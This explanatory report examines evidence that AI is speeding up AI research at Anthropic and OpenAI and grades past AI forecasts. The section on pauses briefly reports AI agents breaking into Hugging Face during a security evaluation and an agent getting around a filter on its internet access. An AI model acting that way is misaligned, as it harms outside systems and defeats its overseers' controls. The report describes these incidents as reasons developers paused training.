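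In AI development, AI had progressed furthest at writing code. By May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the lines of code merged at Anthropic. It had also begun to run small experiments. According to Anthropic, its staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor between 2023 and 2025, and coding agents then started to write and edit whole files. By June 2026, agents could run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

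On 6 September, OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. The claim also covers only well-defined tasks, and turning a vague idea into such a task is a large part of research.

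Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. But the study shows that an agent can do all the practical work on a question without reaching an answer that experts accept.

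AI can write the software for a large training run, but the speed of the chips still limits how quickly the run finishes. Anthropic also doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude create new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

AI also helps with evaluation, for example by reviewing code at Anthropic and grading answers during training. The blogger thezvi cites a result that AI peer reviewers catch more than 50% of major errors, compared with 27% for human reviewers, but warns that this doesn't show that the AI's findings are more useful.

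### Measuring AI's share of research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A person still supervises the work that Claude leads. This rise is extremely fast, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a systematic error in Claude's ratings would affect the estimate.

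A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out another problem with any measure of this kind, which is that having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month without AI, then adds 35 small analyses that nobody would have bothered with before, all led by Claude. Claude's share is now 35 ÷ 135, or 26%, although the original 100 tasks take as long as before. The measure can also understate Claude's effect, because Claude may greatly speed up a task that a person leads.

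Another approach is to ask employees how much more they get done with AI. In March, the median answer from Anthropic's research staff was about four times as much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier risk report, recommended that Anthropic reframe its survey questions, ask more people and offer finer answer options. METR also wanted other evidence that would show progress earlier. Its trial with programmers had shown that people can believe AI has sped them up when it has slowed them down.

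The companies also benefit from impressive figures. *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, by James in Tom's Hardware, points out that Anthropic's June figures were all self-reported and unaudited, and that they came days after the company had filed to go public.

A more direct test is whether the models themselves now improve faster.

### Anthropic's definition of a dramatic acceleration

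Anthropic had committed itself to a version of this test in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July and includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can reach this threshold in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate.

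Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling in pace, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even more acceleration. Doubling Anthropic's staff or chips alone wouldn't count. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not count either, because models might still improve less than twice as fast.

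The company's statements changed quickly that autumn. The table combines Zinner's account of the documents with figures from thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

| Date in 2026 | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | acceleration by a factor of less than 2 |
| September | system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times as fast, no sustained doubling |
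| 26 October | share prospectus | no current model designated as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | first amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |
| 9 November | system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | second amendment | threshold met |

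(A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.)

The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, so the table alone doesn't show that research there sped up sharply between September and November. In the last amendment, Anthropic says it based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. According to the Mythos card, Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to being able to replace the whole research staff. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian summary of a Gizmodo article, also stresses that there is no evidence of a system that improves itself without people.

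The pace may also have nearly doubled well before the announcement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR had seen the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

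The largest change between September and December was in what Anthropic was willing to conclude and in how much of the evidence an outside organisation had examined. The company's record suggests that a delay in recognising faster progress is normal. In the November amendments, it admits that it has previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A benchmark can show faster progress only after the faster research has produced a model to test.

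Readers can't check Anthropic's forecast because the company hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence, because Anthropic gave METR access to unpublished data. Its central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research.

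If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI's extra help would have been 1.2. On this reading, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2) as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic would then have doubled its pace compared with the earlier one, but not quite compared with what it would have been in 2026 without AI's extra help. The range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough that Anthropic may or may not have doubled its pace by either comparison.

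The report surprised some close observers. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had graded Amodei's forecast about code, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

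There are good reasons to be cautious about that extrapolation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only one company over about a year, and one unusually successful model can make a year look like the start of a trend.

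Ramez Naam made a different objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September. By his reading, OpenAI's scores on real research tasks had been flat. Flat scores on hard tasks are evidence against the idea that models were close to doing all of the research. Models could still have greatly sped up the easier tasks, and most research includes both kinds.

### Why release dates mislead

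People outside the companies often judge the pace of progress by how frequently new models come out, but release frequency also depends on how a developer divides its progress into releases. A company that improves its models by 12 points a year can release two models that each gain 6 points or twelve that each gain 1, and its progress over the year is the same. Anthropic's releases of Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in early November may seem fast, but their timing alone doesn't show how much the models improved. Cursor releases a new version of its Tab model every two hours, but it doesn't invent a new method for each version.

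Public releases can also understate progress. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The acceleration is much clearer when the company's internal models are included. An earlier system card, for a Haiku model, estimated progress at about 1.7 times the old rate, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times.

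Counting internal models is right for measuring research but can mislead a forecaster, because when a method ships also depends on the delay before release. Suppose a company has a new training method working in January that would otherwise have taken until June to develop. Research has sped up, but if the first model that uses the method comes out in June, customers may see no change for five months.

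### The parts that don't speed up

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a programmer gains from faster coding, applies to research as well. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is a share of the time the work took before AI. If AI speeds up work that took half of that time tenfold, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

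| Share of the work sped up | Whole, if that share goes 10 times as fast | Whole, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20.0 |

The first row uses the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic. If AI gave no other help, progress could speed up by a factor of 1.4 at most, well below METR's central estimate. AI therefore probably also speeds up a lot of the work that people lead, unless something else explains most of the acceleration. But the two shares aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers the work the company does now, including work it wouldn't have done before.

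Large training runs are the clearest example of a part that stays slow. The table shows invented figures for one method at each of the five steps.

| Step | Months without AI | Speed-up | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Code | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Small experiments | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Large run | 3 | none | 3.0 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 12 | about 2 | 5.9 |

Developing the method now takes half as long, and the large run takes up half of that time. Even if AI then wrote the code instantly, the total would fall only from 5.9 months to 5.5. Small experiments speed up less than coding in this example because they also need chips. An agent that proposes fifty experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the computing time to run them.

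A developer can buy more chips, but not quickly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion, about 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045. AI could also find algorithms that need less computation, which would shorten the training run for a model of a given quality. The developer might instead use the saved computation to train a better model in the same time.

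The formula assumes that the steps follow one another, and this is where people who expect a rapid acceleration disagree with it. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats progress as a sum. Its author guesses that software, meaning better algorithms, data and tools, supplied about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and computing power the rest. An AI that could fully automate research might make software progress ten times as fast. Total progress would then be

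0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

times as fast as before. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 for the same half and the same tenfold speed-up. The sum makes sense if better software improves models while computing power grows at its usual rate. The formula makes sense if each improvement has to wait for a run that nobody can hurry.

The presentation accepts that costly experiments, the need to retrain models from scratch and diminishing returns might all hinder acceleration, but considers none of them decisive. Diminishing returns are the hardest to assess. If researchers find the easy improvements first, each further improvement takes more work, so some of AI's help only maintains the existing pace. Thezvi reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the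 evidence.

AI should speed up small changes to methods more than large ones. A developer can try a variant of GRPO with new code and fairly small experiments. A new architecture has to be tested in a large training run and the post-training that follows, and Alibaba found that some harmful changes looked fine until then. AI research also does little to make firms adopt its results faster, and most of these firms have been slow to adopt AI.

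### Pauses, and proposals to slow down

A trend line shows how fast models improved while developers kept training them. In the second half of 2026, developers several times stopped.

In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had later paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

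A second round followed in September. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a filter on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that, at the end of the month, OpenAI held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

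Faster research can cause such delays. Anthropic warns investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A flaw in one model could also pass into the models it helps to build, where people would find it hard to detect. If AI halves the time a method takes to develop but safety testing takes as long as before, testing becomes a larger share of the total time, and the developer has to test less or wait for the tests to finish.

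Some AI company leaders want to slow progress deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Observer quotes him as saying that progress "will still seem fast" after a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. In a second essay, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei listed five elements he thinks any effective AI law should at least contain. OpenAI's Pachocki would instead tie the pace to limits on pre-training loss.

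Support for a slowdown doesn't mean that one will happen. Anthropic committed unilaterally to outside evaluators, but it wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. It took a similar position in June, when it said it would slow or pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. James thought this obviously wouldn't happen.

Commercial incentives favour faster AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI develop better AI, the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But Playtech reports that the founders acknowledge in a letter to investors that safe development may require a slower pace, especially when AI itself is speeding up progress.

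Pauses of the length seen so far hardly alter a trend over several years. A six-week pause takes up 12% of a year, so a company working at twice its old pace would still make about 1.8 times as much progress that year as it used to. The same pause takes up 23% of a six-month forecast period. A method that was due one month before the deadline would arrive about two weeks after it, even if the forecaster judged the pace of research correctly.

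## How accurate short-term AI forecasts have been

Most of the forecasts so far came from individuals, several of whom run or work for AI companies. Since 2022 a few organisations have collected forecasts from larger groups, fixed the resolution criteria in advance and published the results. Nearly all their questions are about what models can do or how much money they earn. Forecasts about methods mostly appear in essays, scenarios and newsletters, which are much harder to grade.

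### The 2022 tournament and the panel that followed

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved on four tests.

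| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question alone, the experts would beat them by about 1.9 bits. General caution about technology can't explain the low AI forecasts, because both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the cost was $7.50.

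Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the four AI tests, "nothing will change" would have been a very inaccurate forecast.

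The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its late-2025 survey, which included questions about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results.

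That looks like five years of progress in a very short time, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast for 2026 was wrong by about three problems.

### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey of 11 questions about the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered at least part of it, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most found it through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Respondents were unusually interested in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

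Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. Seven questions asked for a number:

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
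| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The other four questions were whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could grade that question.

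The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

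The forecasts about public concern and revenue were further off. The median forecast for public concern was about three times too high, while actual revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, since the three companies were already at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have been too low, at $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

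Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained it, though only 58% did for revenue. The average is close to 80%, but this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes. If one outcome had been very different, it would have fallen outside most people's ranges.

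People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made short-term forecasts about as accurately as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risks. So a good record over one year is little help in deciding whose forecast for 2040 to believe.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The survey closed on 25 January, and most of the answers won't be known until the year ends.

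Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third in the 2025 survey, has already checked her own predictions for 2026. In January she chose five pairs of tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Those probabilities imply that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December.

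According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by 13 August AI had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple but playable visual novel. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks by producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, though it might not have been able to write the paper unaided. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding. Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Two AI models did much of the grading, but she overruled them in places.

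In another post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts for 2025, by contrast, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

None of these surveys asked how developers would train their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to predict this in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. His essay "What 2026 Looks Like" describes what might happen in each year from 2022 to 2026.

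In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2025, bigger models are no longer the exciting thing, and developers instead have models run longer before they answer, in what he called "bureaucracies". He explained to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he meant several agents that call on one another and review one another's work. In the forecast, developers are also working out how to train these bureaucracies and make them better at learning as they go.

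Much of this had happened by 2025. Reasoning models worked through problems at length before answering, GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and coding agents ran for long periods. Of the texts published before o1, the essay comes closest to a dated public forecast of reasoning models.

But the details of Kokotajlo's forecast were less accurate. It predicted that in 2024 some systems would write a stream of notes to themselves, get distracted and end up producing gibberish, even after fine-tuning. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering and gave better answers as a result. Kokotajlo also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, code and web research instead. And although Cursor retrains models on its users' feedback, the leading developers still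 hadn't solved learning on the job by December 2026.

In the essay, Kokotajlo predicted that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026. This looks right, since Anthropic's agent for office work had reached more than 600,000 organisations by May. He also imagined assistants playing video games with their users, but he told Collier that he should have considered how expensive it is for a model to process a game's images.

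*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024. It counts 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 of 9 right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

One of the most impressive claims was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Two of the worst were that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that growth in the use of chatbots would slow. The grader spent only about an hour judging the claims, mostly by intuition. One claim, that in 2022 "the hype is building", was easy to get right.

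### *AI 2027* so far

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many numerical forecasts, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they estimate that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that speed, an event the scenario places 12 months after publication would take about 18 months.

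In the scenario, the best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score by then was 74.5%. The scenario's figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with the actual figure of about $20 billion.

The team averaged by category to get the 65% figure, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate the result. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%. Both methods are defensible, but using the plain average shortens the delay on a 12-month forecast from six months to four.

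How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and in February the team thought progress was well behind that schedule. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected. METR's figures from the autumn imply that Anthropic was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI. METR measured progress in capabilities rather than in software research alone, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the forecast looks much better than it did in February.

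In one forecast about methods due in 2025, the scenario predicted that "finishes training" would become a misnomer because developers would frequently update their models. The team graded this as accurate because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built on the same base model. A reader gave it only a B or B-minus because the scenario never defined "frequently", which the reader had taken to mean daily or weekly. A team member replied on the AI Futures Project blog that continual learning isn't due yet because the scenario places it in early 2027.

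*AI 2027* also predicts that models will start reasoning in internal vectors, or lists of numbers, in early 2027. A model that reasons in text feeds only its chosen token back into its first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 5,000 16-bit numbers could carry up to 80,000 bits. The model could therefore keep much more of its earlier work, but people could no longer read its reasoning. DeepSeek's published recipe for V4 still has the model reason in text. Most leading companies don't publish their recipes, so outsiders may not learn straight away if one switches.

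### Two practitioners' lists for 2026

People who train and run models for a living also make forecasts, usually around New Year. Raschka published his at the end of 2025. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running language models cheaply, followed a few days later with *2026 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecast for 2026 | Source | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR spreads beyond mathematics and code | Raschka | NVIDIA also trained models to search |
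| More inference-time compute | Raschka | DeepSeek-V4 offers a setting for maximum reasoning |
| Progress comes more from inference than from training | Raschka | Pre-training loss fell faster at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| More Gated DeltaNet and Mamba layers | Raschka | Alibaba and NVIDIA released large hybrids |
| Output becomes orders of magnitude faster | The Kaitchup | NVIDIA reported a fivefold advantage for one model |
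| Reinforcement learning in pre-training | The Kaitchup | DeepSeek still did it afterwards |
| Four-bit number formats everywhere | The Kaitchup | Already spreading in 2025 |

Raschka was mostly right, largely because he expected existing trends to continue. RLVR spread, as he predicted. He had named chemistry and biology as likely fields, but the clearest examples are in search and office software. His riskiest claim was that a larger share of progress would come from inference and tools than from training. Nobody can divide progress that precisely, but the rapid fall in pre-training loss is evidence against the claim. It is too early to judge his forecast of continual learning in 2027.

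The Kaitchup's headline names three changes, but the article argues for only one, faster output. On a good home computer, a small model produced about 155 tokens a second, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning took over two minutes. At 100 times that speed, the same reasoning would take just over a second, and people could use long reasoning for everyday questions. The Kaitchup expected the gain to come mainly from cheaper specialised chips. The fivefold advantage NVIDIA reported for Nemotron 3 Ultra is large but far below 100-fold, and it came partly from a hybrid architecture.

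Four-bit formats store each number in 4 bits instead of the once-normal 8 or 16, which saves memory and time. The Kaitchup itself says that developers adopted them quickly in 2025, and that OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in a four-bit format that August. The forecast was therefore about how far a working method would spread, and "everywhere" is too vague to grade.

Neither list mentions on-policy distillation, the best candidate for a new training stage in 2026, even though researchers had shown by 2024 that it works in language models.

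### Eight years of the *State of AI Report*

The annual *State of AI Report* has the longest record. Its makers publish about ten forecasts each year and grade them the next. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a success rate of 48% if partial hits are counted as misses. Many of the forecasts were about unlikely events, so a rate near 50% doesn't mean the forecasting was no better than a coin toss.

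About eight of the 69 predictions concern how developers build or train models. The forecasters graded five as hits, one as partial and two as misses, but some of these grades are generous, and on a strict reading only three of the eight came true. In 2021, they predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. They counted it as a hit when a model came close to that score with about a fifth. They also predicted that transformers would help game-playing agents surpass human performance in rich environments, and counted that as a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction".

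Three of the eight forecasts described a tenfold change to an existing model: one ten times as large as DeepMind's Gato, one trained on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla, and one with a tenth of the parameters of Google's CoAtNet. Such forecasts are easy to state precisely, but they can't cover a method that nobody has tried.

### Which way the errors go

People who follow AI often say that forecasters underestimate benchmark gains. Of ten median forecasts (four from the 2022 tournament, five from the 2025 survey and one from the institute's panel), seven were too low, two were nearly exact and one was too high. But these results aren't independent, because an advance such as RLVR raises many scores at once.

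The error also depends on who is forecasting. In the 2025 survey, where most respondents followed AI closely, two of the five median forecasts were too low, two were nearly exact and one was too high, which gives little reason to adjust such a group's next forecast upwards. All five forecasts from the broader panels of experts and superforecasters were too low. Four of those forecasts looked about three years ahead, so the longer horizon may explain part of the difference.

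A second common belief is that forecasters overestimate take-up. The seven forecasts that bear on it split almost evenly:

- Too high: AI writing 90% of code across the industry, agents changing companies' output in 2025, AI agents making more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and the spread of AI propaganda.
- Too low: the three companies' revenue in the 2025 survey, OpenAI's revenue in *AI 2027*, and the number of people who use chatbots.

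The forecasts that were too high were about people or organisations handing a particular job over to AI, while those that were too low were about total users or total spending. Revenue can grow without new customers if existing ones use more, but handing over a job requires access, trust and new habits. So the belief that short-term forecasts are too high seems right for specific kinds of work and wrong for AI use as a whole. However, this is based on only seven forecasts, and the two about revenue overlap because both include OpenAI in 2025.

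A third belief is that people seldom name a new method before someone has shown that it works. Only three changes since 2024 are large enough to test this: reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, hybrid attention and on-policy distillation. Kokotajlo predicted reasoning models three years early but expected developers to train them on games. Sasha Rush backed designs related to today's hybrid layers in 2022, when he bet that the transformer would lose its lead. Neither of the two lists for 2026 included on-policy distillation, even though it already existed.

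The three cases are consistent with the claim that some people see the general direction years ahead but that nobody reliably predicts what form the changes will take and when they will come. Three cases are too few to establish a rule.

### Which forecasts people choose to grade

People who write forecasting questions prefer things they can measure. Cotra admits that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Developers can also train models directly on such tasks using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which requires results that can be checked. Faster progress on these tasks than she expected may therefore be weak evidence of progress on messier work, such as planning a wedding.

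Epoch AI suggests that the 2025 forecasters did worse on AI's real-world effects partly because they had less data to extrapolate. Lack of data is an even bigger problem when forecasting training methods, since the leading companies publish little about theirs.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years. Those benchmarks then stop being useful for measuring progress. There are also too few resolved AI forecasts to show whether the forecasters are well calibrated.

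Even a carefully written question can produce results that mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel to predict how votes would be split between several scenarios, and reported the shares as the scenarios' probabilities. A scenario's vote share can differ greatly from its probability. If everyone thinks one scenario has a 55% chance and votes for the likeliest, that scenario gets all the votes. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

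The record is also skewed because people grade old forecasts that became famous and rarely grade the ones that were forgotten. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), for example, is at least the third evaluation of one well-known essay from 2024.

Selection effects matter when judging "What 2026 Looks Like". If 200 people had written similar stories in 2021, each with a 1% chance of doing as well by luck, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, and people would be reading that one today. There probably weren't 200 stories that detailed, but there were many shorter predictions.

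A forecaster's later predictions are a fairer test of skill. Kokotajlo entered the 2025 survey before anyone knew the answers and came 41st of 413. This makes luck a less convincing explanation for the essay's accuracy, although the survey had only 11 questions and none was about methods.

The *State of AI Report* grades every forecast it makes. One of its forecasts for 2027, not yet graded, is that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with the underlying model unchanged. This forecast of continual learning has a number and a deadline, and the fixed model rules out the explanation that a newer model caused the improvement. The wording leaves unclear whether an improvement from keeping better notes would count.

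## How to put a probability on a change within months

The table compares the seven cases. The five dates are for coding agents in the case on code, office agents in the case on agents in the workforce, and hybrid models in the case on the transformer. The dates don't apply to Sutskever's forecast, because he forecast the end of a method.

| Case | Size of change | Shown to work | First shipped | Copied by rivals | Standard among leading developers | Common among users | Forecast for | What happened |
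|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | new training stage | January 2025 | September 2024 | January 2025 | by December 2025 | no count | 2025, loosely (Kokotajlo) | arrived slightly earlier |
| End of pre-training "as we know it" | new balance between stages | – | – | – | – | – | no date (Sutskever) | true of 2025, less so of 2026 |
| AI writing 90% of code | new main use | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | early 2026 | during 2026 | September 2025 (Amodei) | about a year late at Anthropic, not yet across the industry |
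| Agents in the workforce | new main use | unclear | by May 2026 | unclear | unclear | not yet | 2025 (Altman) | software in 2025, offices in 2026 |
| Continual learning | new training method | in research models | not yet | not yet | not yet | not yet | December 2026 (Douglas) | not by early December |
| Replacement of the transformer | new architecture | by September 2025 | September 2025 | by July 2026 | 2026, open-weight models only | no count | January 2027 (Rush) | hybrids only |
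| AI-led research | new way of developing methods | late 2026, in part | in-house, 2026 | 2026 | not yet | – | 1.9 times the speed by December 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about 1.7 times at Anthropic |

The forecasts differ most in whether somebody already had the method working. Amodei and Altman predicted more of something that existed when they spoke, and for software both were right within about a year. The forecasts by Douglas and Rush depended on something that nobody had shown to work at full scale, and with weeks left before their deadlines, it is still missing in both cases.

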